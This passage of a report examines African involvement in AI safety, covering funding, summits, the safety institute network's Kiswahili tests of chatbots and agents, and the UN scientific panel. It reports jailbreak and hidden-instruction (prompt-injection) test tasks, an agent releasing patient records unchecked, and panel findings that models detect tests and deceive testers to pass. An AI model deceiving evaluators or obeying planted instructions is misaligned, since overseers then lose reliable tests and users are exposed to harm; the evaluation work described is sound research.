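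UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists more than six publications, over 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. These are probably targets for the hub's three years rather than results, since the page names no publication, researcher or country. If so, six publications in three years would be about the same rate as ILINA's.

The number of publications is also a poor measure of their value. Ireri and colleagues' paper gives other researchers a method they can use, and if someone carries out the tests, it could matter more than ten essays on the importance of African voices.

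### How many places go to Africans

ILINA and AI Safety East Africa select only or mainly Africans, but the two Cape Town fellowships are open to applicants worldwide.

The 10 cooperative AI fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African. The other six countries each had at least one fellow, so between two and four fellows were African. An AI-written listing, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, gives a minimum of 30% from South Africa. If the organisers met it, four fellows were African, three from South Africa and one from Sudan. These figures assume that each fellow counts towards only one country.

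Four places in ten would be a respectable share for a programme with over 1,000 applicants from around the world, but four people is a small gain in African research capacity for about $200,000. Building that capacity was only one of the organisers' aims, though. They also wanted to make Cape Town an international centre and to offer a place to researchers who struggle to get visas for Britain or the United States.

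PIBBSS accepts applications from all countries and announced no minimum share of places for Africans. Its preference for applicants with doctoral-level experience may reduce the number of Africans who qualify. There is no particular reason to expect it to admit Africans at the same rate as the cooperative AI fellowship, which would give them between four and eight of its 20 places.

### Weak points

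The usual career path starts with a free introductory course, followed by a paid local fellowship. A few people then get a fellowship abroad and later a job. The first step is cheap and attracts many applicants. The later steps depend on funding, mentors and employers from outside Africa.

Grants of known size to ILINA's coordinator, AI Safety South Africa and the cooperative AI fellowship total $675,000, including a $100,000 pledge from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, accounts for $411,000, or 61%. None of the known grants came from an African government, company or foundation, although the University of Cape Town provides research positions and facilities. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa also rely on fiscal sponsors, organisations that receive and administer grants for them. A change of priorities at Open Philanthropy could therefore close much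 of the field.

Critics might add that donors decide what African researchers study. Open Philanthropy's description of its grant, which features longtermism prominently, and ILINA's 2025 question about making governments more concerned both give this criticism some support. However, donors also look for people who already share their interests, and Abungu has argued for attention to catastrophic risk under his own name for years. ILINA's 2026 list also contains less of the donors' vocabulary, which is hard to explain if they control the agenda. A second large funder with different interests would do more to make researchers independent than a change of wording.

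Computing takes a small share of the budgets. The cooperative AI fellowship set aside 2%, or about $410 per fellow. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would rent a powerful chip for 164 hours, about a week of continuous use. Lambda's donation eased the shortage for that group, but a volunteer in Kampala or Lusaka has no such donor. The UCT AI Initiative and the Mozilla Foundation brought together 35 African experts at a workshop to plan shared computing for researchers, but the chips have not yet been provided.

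Mentors are also scarce. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight for its fellows, and none lists an African affiliation. They work at institutions in North America, Europe and Singapore, at Google DeepMind, or at the foundation itself. Research managers in Cape Town provided daily support, and one of them, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at the university. AI Safety East Africa has African facilitators, but too few to admit most applicants.

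Successful alumni often leave the continent, or at least work for employers elsewhere. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa cite alumni's places at GovAI, MATS and BlueDot as evidence that their training works, and AI Safety Hub Nigeria coaches students for similar programmes. The career of Sumaya Nur Adan, who wrote with Abungu in 2023, illustrates that the jobs are elsewhere. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*, she was a fellow at GovAI, advised the British government on AI risk and is now affiliated with Oxford.

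An African researcher at the British institute may do more for Swahili safety tests than one in an unfunded office in Nairobi. But a ministry that needs someone to assess a hospital chatbot gains little from a graduate who has moved to London. The groups don't report how many alumni still work in Africa, so it is unclear which outcome is more common. The cooperative AI fellowship advertised possible later positions at the Cape Town hub, and a few permanent posts of that kind would probably keep more people in Africa than another round of short fellowships.

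### Can the field be counted on two hands?

On a broad definition of safety, the number of people doing AI safety work in Africa is clearly higher than one Nigerian organiser has claimed. The organiser put it at ten or fewer, most of them doing it alongside other work. The hub alone lists 20 student places, and 16 of the white paper's 25 authors gave affiliations with four South African institutions or with Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana.

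On a narrow definition, the claim may be close to correct. Published descriptions of ILINA and AI Safety South Africa list eight staff between them, including people who organise events or hold other jobs, and Abungu is at Cambridge. ILINA almost certainly has other researchers whom these descriptions leave out. Counting fellows would add more people for a few months each year. At a guess, perhaps ten to twenty people in Africa have lasting paid work on severe AI risk. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa could replace this guess with a figure by publishing how many researchers they employ, and for how many hours a week.

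## African states at the AI summits and in the safety institute network

Few Africans are paid to work on severe AI risk, so much of the continent's formal participation is through the ministers and envoys who attend international meetings. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have attended since the first AI summit in 2023, and Kenya has also tested models alongside other countries' safety institutes. Attendance is easy to document, but it is much harder to find a clause that was included because an African delegation asked for it. The best evidence of African influence comes from the model tests.

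### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states among the 28 countries at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They were about a tenth of the participating countries, whereas African states make up more than a quarter of United Nations members. A photograph published with Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* shows Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, and Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire.

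*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because a model does not act as humans intend. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

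The declaration also contains a good deal about development. It opens with the benefits of AI, including for health, education and food security. The governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and agreed that each country might classify risks according to its own circumstances. Those passages suit African governments well, but Brazil, India and Indonesia were also there and had similar interests. A joint declaration doesn't record who proposed what. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the development clauses, but there is no public evidence that they wrote them.

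At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries, none of them African, and the European Union adopted a declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined a wider ministerial statement the next day. That statement was more specific about catastrophe than the Bletchley text. The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, and they agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. None of the sixteen companies that separately promised to publish safety frameworks was African.

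Three African governments have signed some of the clearest language on catastrophic risk that any summit produced, but it seems to have had little effect at home. Iluobe and Selvan's study rates all three governments' strategies medium-high or high on safety, but mostly because they address present harms. The ratings also aren't evidence that the summits raised concern about any kind of AI risk, since hosts were more likely to invite governments that were already active on AI policy.

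### Paris and New Delhi

More African governments signed the statement from France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 than had signed those from earlier summits. Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa signed, as did the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused. The signatories listed wider access to AI as their first priority, followed by trustworthy systems, innovation, work and the environment. They praised the earlier summits for their progress on safety but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm.

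The signatories of the Paris statement named the Kigali summit of April 2025 among the events at which they would follow up on their commitments. This put an African meeting on the international calendar but did not commit anyone to take action there.

India then held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. It organised the programme around "people, planet and progress", and sharing AI resources more widely was one of the main themes. Safety remained one of several subjects on the agenda. Switzerland offered to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

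### Whether African states changed the agenda

African governments almost certainly welcomed the summits' move towards development and access, because development dominates their strategies and public statements. Of the ten governments whose speeches Iluobe and Selvan read, nine are rated high for development and Morocco is rated medium.

It is much less likely that African states caused the change in agenda. The host chooses a summit's title, themes and guest list, and France and India were the two hosts that changed the agenda. France wanted investment and an alternative to American dominance, while India wanted to speak for the Global South. African states were useful allies for both, but nothing on the public record shows that either host acted on an African request.

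African signatures grew from three to seven, but France invited many more countries than Britain had, so the African total would probably have risen whatever the subject. The new subject may also have made more African governments want to come. The drafts of the Paris statement and each government's comments on them would be much better evidence of whether it did than the list of signatories.

African delegates asked for access, at least in general terms. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, did so even at a technical meeting on safety in San Francisco in November 2024, where he spoke of ensuring that "the benefits of innovation are accessible to all nations", according to Mabonga's report for Kenya's state news agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. This shows what Kenya wanted, though almost any country's delegate could have said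 the same.

### The supposed Kenyan summit of 2024

Segun and colleagues list Kenya as the host of an AI Safety Summit in 2024, between South Korea and France. This is almost certainly a mistake. When the Bletchley summit opened, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that South Korea would host the next one in six months and France another a year later, Computer Weekly reported. The summit after Seoul was held in Paris.

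The white paper gives no details of the Kenyan event. The claim may come from confusion with Kenya's entry into the institute network that year, or with its part in a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The error would lead readers who rely on the white paper to think that an African government had already set the agenda of one of these summits, but none had by the end of the New Delhi meeting.

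### Kenya's seat in the institute network

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, announced the safety institute network at the Seoul summit, and its members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the initial members as the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya. Kenya was the only one that had not signed the Seoul statement of intent that led to the network. Germany and Italy had signed it but were not initial members.

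It is unclear why Kenya got a place in the network. President Ruto made a state visit to Washington in the week of the Seoul summit, and the United States was the network's first chair, so good relations between the two governments may have helped, though this is a guess. Kenya had also attended both earlier summits, which made it an obvious choice for a network that wanted an African member.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the network's members as AI safety institutes "and government mandated offices" that work on safety and evaluation. A government can therefore join without creating an institute by giving the job to an existing office, which is much cheaper than building a laboratory.

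Reports on the safety institute network's tests credit the Kiswahili sections to "Kenya AISI", and AISI usually stands for "AI safety institute". But Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although the Kenyan team had already taken part in two rounds of tests by then.

Stephanie Kasaon's involvement can help to reconcile the two accounts. She co-authored the white paper, which gives her affiliation as the AI Action Lab, and contributed to both test reports. Judging by the order of the names, Kenya's team had the same four members each time. "Kenya AISI" was therefore probably a label for a small group working on the government's behalf, at least some of whom had jobs elsewhere, rather than an institution with its own building, budget and staff.

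Brookings described "Africa's exclusion" from the network's discussions in May 2025, which was not literally true because Kenya had joined six months earlier. However, Kenya represents only itself and has no mandate from the African Union to represent other countries. It can pass on what it learns, but other African governments, such as Zambia's, have no right to receive it.

### Testing chatbots in Kiswahili

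The network's main joint activity has been testing models. It ran a pilot in November 2024, followed by a second exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The network published a summary of the second exercise in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) later gave the full account.

Singapore led the exercise, which worked as follows:

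1. The institutes took English prompts from three existing collections. There were 251 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into the other nine languages by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the results.
3. Singapore put the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
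4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.
5. People fluent in each language judged the answers again, and their verdicts decided the published scores.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not state which score belongs to which model. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to trick them. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

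In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 points in some categories of harm, so a Kenyan school could get a fairly safe chatbot or a poor one depending on which model it downloaded. Because the results are anonymous, the school can't use the report to choose between them.

The Kenyan team described how the models failed but gave no percentages of its own. Many answers mixed Kiswahili with English, and some repeated the prompt or answered a different question. One model declined to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Other answers gave some of the steps for an illegal act before explaining that it was against the law. The same prompt in English sometimes produced a clearer refusal.

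The automatic judge also made mistakes, such as failing to count an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. But overall, its judgments of whether an answer was acceptable differed from those of the Kenyan reviewers in no more than 5% of cases, compared with 18.9% in Japanese.

That agreement may be inflated. The Japanese team noted that its reviewers could see the automatic verdicts while they worked, and people who see a verdict first tend to agree with it. If the Kenyan reviewers saw them too, the low figure is weaker evidence about the judge than it seems.

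The network also tested whether Mistral Large could carry out cyberattacks. Japan and South Korea translated one set of those tasks, but nobody produced a Kiswahili version. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) stressed the importance of reliable tests in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological capabilities, neither of which the Kiswahili tests covered.

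### Testing agents in Kiswahili

The third joint testing exercise dealt with agents. The network published the results in July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which included Kiswahili, and Britain led a part on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

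Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for sending email or reading a file. It could use the tools or simply reply. Reviewers then read everything it had done, including its reasoning, and marked the attempt as a pass or a fail. There were three kinds of task:

- **A malicious request**, such as getting hold of someone else's chat history. The agent should refuse.
- **A harmless request with a trap**, in which a file or web page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should do the job and ignore the instruction.
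- **A harmless request that is vague or risky**, such as sending a document to "John" when the user knows two people of that name. The agent should ask, or leave out anything sensitive.

Most tasks came from public collections, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they needed. The institutes then translated the tasks into the exercise's eight other languages, so reviewers in Singapore, Tokyo and Paris marked agents on fraud tasks written by Kenyans. The ten tasks were only about 6% of the 156 in each language, but they are the clearest case in the summits or the network of something that exists because an African team took part.

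The exercise tested two unnamed models, a large one that only its developer can run (Model A) and a smaller one that anyone can download (Model B). The Kiswahili results follow, with totals for each kind of task calculated from the Kenyan team's figures.

| Kind of task | Tasks per model | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request with a trap | 38 | 79% | 32% |
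| Vague or risky request | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

These scores are poor, but not especially poor for Kiswahili. Across all languages, Model A averaged about 46% and Model B about 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, a gap of three to five points from the average could easily be chance. The main weakness was in the agents themselves, since neither reached 60% in any language, including English.

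Model B's 80% failure rate in Kiswahili counts harmless failures as well as harmful ones, so it is not the share of requests on which the model did harm. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools on a vague one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out properly. The institutes also warned that errors in translating the tools caused some failures.

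Model A's Kiswahili result on fraud tasks with a hidden instruction looks too good. It passed all 13 tasks in Kiswahili, but only 31% of them in English and 8% in Mandarin, and a model is unlikely to be that much safer in Kiswahili. The agents sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without treating it as an order, which counted as a pass, and the translation may have made that more common. Reviewers in different countries may also have applied the rules differently. If Model A had passed these 13 tasks at the same rate in Kiswahili as in English, its overall score would have been 45%, almost exactly the average.

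The Kenyan team concluded that fraud was harder for the models to detect than leaks, since they passed 32% of fraud tasks and 38% of leak tasks. The figures for Model A suggest the opposite:

| Model A, Kiswahili | Fraud | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 39% | 21% |
| Harmless request with a trap | 100% | 68% |
| Vague or risky request | no tasks | 72% |
| All tasks | 49% | 52% |

Model A did better on fraud than on leaks in both kinds of task that allow a comparison. Its overall score is higher for leaks only because that set includes 25 vague or risky requests, which Model A handled well, and the fraud set has none. A Kenyan bank that read only the totals might wrongly worry more about fraud than about leaks.

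The team's written observations are probably more useful than its percentages. Model B often switched to English halfway through a task, and replied in the right language only 74% of the time. It was also more willing than Model A to help with phishing and impersonation. Model A was more consistent, but it agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them or whether the patients had consented. Clinics that plan to use such agents should test whether they release records this way, and could do so with a few dozen invented records.

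The institutes again used models as judges, this time two, which disagreed with the human reviewers on about 38% and 42% of tasks in Kiswahili. Disagreement was comparably high only in Hindi and Telugu. The judges were generally too lenient, for instance when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. A laboratory that wants to test agents in Kiswahili can't yet rely on a model to grade the results, so fluent reviewers are the main cost.

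### What changed after the tests

In response to the second exercise, the organisers of the third added the second judge, translated the instructions given to the models, and asked reviewers to record more about the quality of each answer. They also kept the automatic verdicts off the reviewers' main sheets. This last change may partly explain why disagreement in Kiswahili rose from 5% or less to around 40%, although the agent tasks were also harder to judge and the judges were different.

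All the participating institutes shared in these lessons, but the Kenyan team also made recommendations specific to Kiswahili, asking for funding for fluent reviewers and for judge models adjusted to the language. It is unclear whether anyone has funded either, or who paid the team for its work so far.

The joint tests' effect on the models is even less certain. Vij and colleagues offered their findings as feedback for developers and suggested testing in every language a model officially supports. No developer has publicly credited the Kiswahili results for a change to a model. *AfriGuard* found that later models refuse harmful requests more reliably in African languages, but those models have improved in many other ways too, and the joint tests probably contributed little to this change.

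The chatbot prompts may remain useful for longer because they are public, as is Moonshot, the free software that Singapore used to run them. A university in Dar es Salaam could test a new model with the same Kiswahili prompts and compare the results with those from 2025, without joining the network or asking Kenya.

### A network without "safety" in its name

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the June 2026 update of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Its members dropped "safety" and "institutes" from the name. The stated purpose of its tests is now to improve the science of evaluation and agree on common testing methods. Seah and colleagues say the scores matter less to them than the methods.

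The list of participants in the third exercise includes every founding member of the network except the United States, its first chair. This doesn't show that the United States has left, but Kenya can't count on support from an American-led body the way it might have in San Francisco.

The new remit suits Kenya in one way, because a country with no institute can contribute as much as a rich one, and perhaps more, to a test in its own language. But a network that concentrates on methods gives its members no power over developers or their release dates, and Kenya gains no right to inspect a frontier model before Kenyans start using it. If a model does badly on a test, Kenya can only publish the result or decline to buy the model, and the anonymous scores make both difficult.

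### Military AI

Kenya had a more prominent role in the separate talks on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. Kenya had earlier hosted a regional consultation for African governments. About sixty states endorsed the resulting "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for efforts to stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Co-hosting gave Kenya more influence than attending alone would have, though the blueprint doesn't show which ideas Kenya contributed. The blueprint is voluntary, whereas the African Union wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Far fewer governments endorsed the declaration at the third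 summit, in Spain in February 2026.

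## African members of United Nations and expert bodies

Every African state has a seat at the United Nations, whereas hosts choose who attends AI summits and the international network of AI safety institutes has only one African member. Since 2023 the UN has created two expert bodies on AI and a forum where all governments can speak. Africans also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which is not a UN project. All of these bodies can publish evidence and try to persuade governments, but they cannot regulate developers or make them hand over a model for testing.

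### The Secretary-General's advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity and advised him on international cooperation. Five came from African states:

- Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist who audits the data used to train AI
- Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer
- Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese university lecturer
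- Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics
- Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy

None of the five was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The body did include Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later helped pay for the cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town.

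The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) raised this exclusion again when it explained the UN's new forum to African readers.

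The body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, both grew partly out of its recommendations. It also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the fund did not yet exist in July 2026. African members signed a report that led to new institutions, and no African delegation can show as much from the summits. But 34 other people signed it, and the published text does not record who argued for what.

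### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Each participating government nominates someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. Thirty countries nominated members for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them, and had also been the only African countries at the Bletchley summit. Nigeria's nominee, Olubunmi Ajala, worked for its communications ministry, and Rwanda's, Crystal Rugege, ran a technology policy centre in Kigali.

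The writers had more control over the text. They included Chinasa Okolo, who later gave the keynote at the launch of Cape Town's African Hub, and Deborah Raji, a Nigerian-Canadian researcher who studies how to audit AI. Olubayo Adekanmbi, the founder of Data Science Nigeria, and Jane Munga, who works on African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, were senior advisers.

The second edition appeared in February 2026. It treats the subjects that African experts have pressed quite differently.

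| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | covered mainly under bias, which had its own section | mentioned as a limit on what models can do; no section on bias |
| Unequal access | a section on the gap between countries in AI research and development | no such section; notes that AI use is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America |
| Labour | a section on jobs, and a discussion of "ghost work" | a section on jobs |
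| Uneven exposure to harm | no section of its own | no section of its own |

Bengio's team narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and left wider questions to other bodies, including the new UN panel. The second edition dropped the section on the research gap even though Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had panel members for both editions, but those members may not have tried to keep it.

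The report lists its writers as a group and does not say who drafted which part. Okolo may have drafted that section, since she has written a good deal about AI in poorer countries, but the economists and policy researchers who worked on the report were also familiar with the gap. Asking Okolo or checking the drafts could settle the question.

### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel publishes an annual assessment of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add briefs on particular subjects. It covers only civilian uses and does not recommend policies. UN officials support its work, but its findings do not need their approval.

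Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its digital office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates. He then proposed 40 names, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026. Eight are from African states, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

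| Member | Country | Field and workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | applied AI; leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | computer science; University of Luxembourg, and co-founder of an AI centre at Université Joseph Ki-Zerbo |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | AI and the natural sciences; Princeton |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | AI scientist; chief executive of CoastGIS |
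| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | interactive visualisation; ETH Zürich |
| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | data science; University of Pretoria |
| Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende | Uganda | computer science; Makerere University |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | human-centred AI; Dalhousie University, Canada |

Africans hold a fifth of the seats, less than Africa's share of UN members. But because each country is limited to two seats, the eight Africans far outnumber the Americans. At least four of the eight work mainly or partly outside Africa. That matters less here than it would for a ministry's adviser, because a professor in Halifax can review research as well as one in Kampala, though she may know less about what is happening in Ugandan clinics.

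No official profile of an African member mentions severe AI risk. Bissyandé comes closest, since IDRC notes that he is also chief scientist at a Luxembourg centre for security, reliability and trust. He and Nakatumba-Nabende belong to the AI4D programme, which also supports the African Hub in Cape Town. AI4D (2026) presented the appointments as a success for its network. The same aid programme therefore backs several of the Africans who now speak on AI internationally, although panel members must disclose conflicts of interest and do not answer to any government.

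### What African members presented

The panel gave its first report to governments in Geneva on 6 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing in seven working groups. Two of the African members presented findings, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session that garbles some names.

El-Assady, speaking for the group on the science of AI, said that advanced models can detect when someone is testing them and deceive the tester to pass. She said that current checks depend on what developers choose to reveal, without rigorous outside audits, and that nobody has an established way to monitor several AI agents working together. These problems are among the main technical reasons for worrying about loss of control.

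Orji led the group on human rights, information and democracy. The group found that false claims written by AI are as persuasive as true ones, and that developers can tune small models to be as persuasive as large ones. If that is right, limiting access to frontier models would do little to stop election propaganda. She said that the studies measure only short-term effects, in a few countries and languages, and that the most exposed populations are the least studied.

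A third group covered security. Its presenter, Balaraman Ravindran of India, thanked a colleague named in the transcript as "Tega", probably Bissyandé. The group reported that attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time in some studies, and listed "loss of control" among the unsolved problems of making AI behave as intended. It concluded that these risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, where missing data makes it harder to predict how a model will fail.

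The panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, gave its most striking African example. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". Most listeners would class this as a present harm, but it could contribute to a catastrophe if a health worker relied on such a translation during a deliberately caused outbreak.

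Africans helped write the document that contains these findings, and every government received it. It is unknown whether the panel would have chosen a Tigrinya example without its African members. Marivate plausibly influenced the choice, since he co-founded Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, but the panel worked by consensus and published no record of who proposed the example.

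### African governments in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Twenty-nine governments spoke in the first day's plenary, some of them for groups of states, and nine of the speakers were African.

| Speaker | Main subjects | Closest approach to severe risk |
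|---|---|---|
| Libya | jobs, data centres, control of data | none |
| Eswatini | public services, culture, children | human authority over how AI develops; cybersecurity |
| Lesotho | skills, open models, usable public data | human oversight; cybersecurity |
| Zambia, for a group of states | equal rights to develop AI, finance | sharing data from safety tests |
| Republic of Congo | research and training | security in general |
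| Algeria | inequality, dependence, disinformation | security in general |
| Botswana | infrastructure and skills | none |
| Kenya | computing power, languages, standards | a common baseline for safety |
| Tanzania | public services, regional cooperation | cybersecurity |

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, came closest to raising the risk of losing control of AI. He said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority", and he wanted rules that states could enforce across borders because he considered voluntary principles insufficient. He did not explain what might go wrong. When African speakers mentioned cybersecurity, they meant the ordinary protection of data and infrastructure, and none of them referred to models that find and exploit flaws on their own. Ressa had described such a model to the same audience that morning, saying it had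 found a 27-year-old flaw in a highly secure operating system.

No African speaker mentioned biological risk, but neither did any of the other 20 speakers except Spain's minister. Georgia's president was the only one to speak of existential risks.

Speeches of three to five minutes are weak evidence of a government's views. The organisers switched off the microphone when time ran out, cutting off Kenya's minister mid-sentence. Other governments spoke the next afternoon or in smaller sessions. Orembo reports that in one of these, on safety, a South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect developing countries' realities. Military AI was also outside the meeting's remit, so African governments had no reason to repeat the African Union's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

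Lesotho endorsed a statement by the African Group, the bloc of African states at the UN, but the Group did not speak separately in that plenary. Libya's leader, Mohamed Menfi, claimed to express "a unified African position". He said Africa had 1.4 billion people but less than 2% of the world's data centres, and compared access to data with access to natural resources, which Africans had refused to give away. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries that includes the African states. It called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for finance, training and technology transfer.

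Zambia made the only African statement with a specific proposal on testing, asking countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data. It was speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which it founded with China, and it also criticised unilateral economic measures and called for stable supply chains. Those last two points suit China, which faces American limits on chip exports, at least as well as they suit Zambia. Sharing test data would help Zambia regardless of whose idea it was, especially as China's developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and test.

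### Does a seat for every state bring influence?

Guterres told the meeting that for the first time "every country has a seat" at the table. The vote on the scientific panel is the best evidence that this matters, because the United States was outvoted, and the three African governments at Bletchley could not have overruled it. The United States had objected that the panel and the Dialogue went well beyond the UN's mandate, and it demanded a recorded vote. It lost by 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

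The panel would have been approved even if every African state that voted for it had voted against it. If all 53 African states other than Tunisia voted in favour, switching their votes would still have left a majority of 64 to 55. African states have more weight as part of the Group of 77, which had long asked for developing countries to help shape AI governance.

That weight shows in the results of the Dialogue. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (particularly children's), and the need for cooperation. The first two closely match what African ministers said. None mentions loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks, although Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* had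 listed safe AI among the meeting's four themes. But governments had agreed the themes, including the divides between countries, before any minister spoke in Geneva, so most of the influence probably came earlier, in negotiations where developing countries acted together.

Travel costs and visas can also make it hard to attend. In April the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support so that poorer countries could take part. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* called for sessions in places that Africans can reach. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, which will make it hard to attend for anyone who struggles to get an American visa. According to a report by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, participants at a side event in Geneva thought that UN processes had created places to talk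 but had not shown how anyone's input changed the outcome.

The larger weakness is that neither the Dialogue nor the panel tests models. The panel reviews existing research. Safety institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, as Orembo points out, and nearly every African state is outside their network. Ressa told the ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit these systems. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found broad agreement at the 2026 meetings that independent evaluation must extend beyond the institutes, but this agreement does not oblige companies to give anyone access to their models.

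The UN may do more to build capacity than to widen access to AI models. Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network, and promised proposals for a global AI fund. UN agencies also launched an online guide to their AI projects, which the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes. The guide lists more than 1,000 projects, but a review of 623 found that only 87 involved more than one agency and that there were far more tools and research papers than training. Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future* reports that Kenya has offered to host a regional centre for AI infrastructure and skills. If funded, these plans could pay for computing time and local testers, but they would not bring access to unreleased models.

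For now, UN venues give African states more influence over what the world discusses, and the institute network gives one of them, Kenya, more influence over how models are tested. The panel offers an easy way to connect the two, because its members assess published research and say they lack evidence from the Global South. A good study of how a frontier model handles outbreak reports in Amharic could be included in the next annual report without needing a vote, a summit invitation or the developer's consent, as long as the model is already on sale.

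## Proposals for an African AI safety institute

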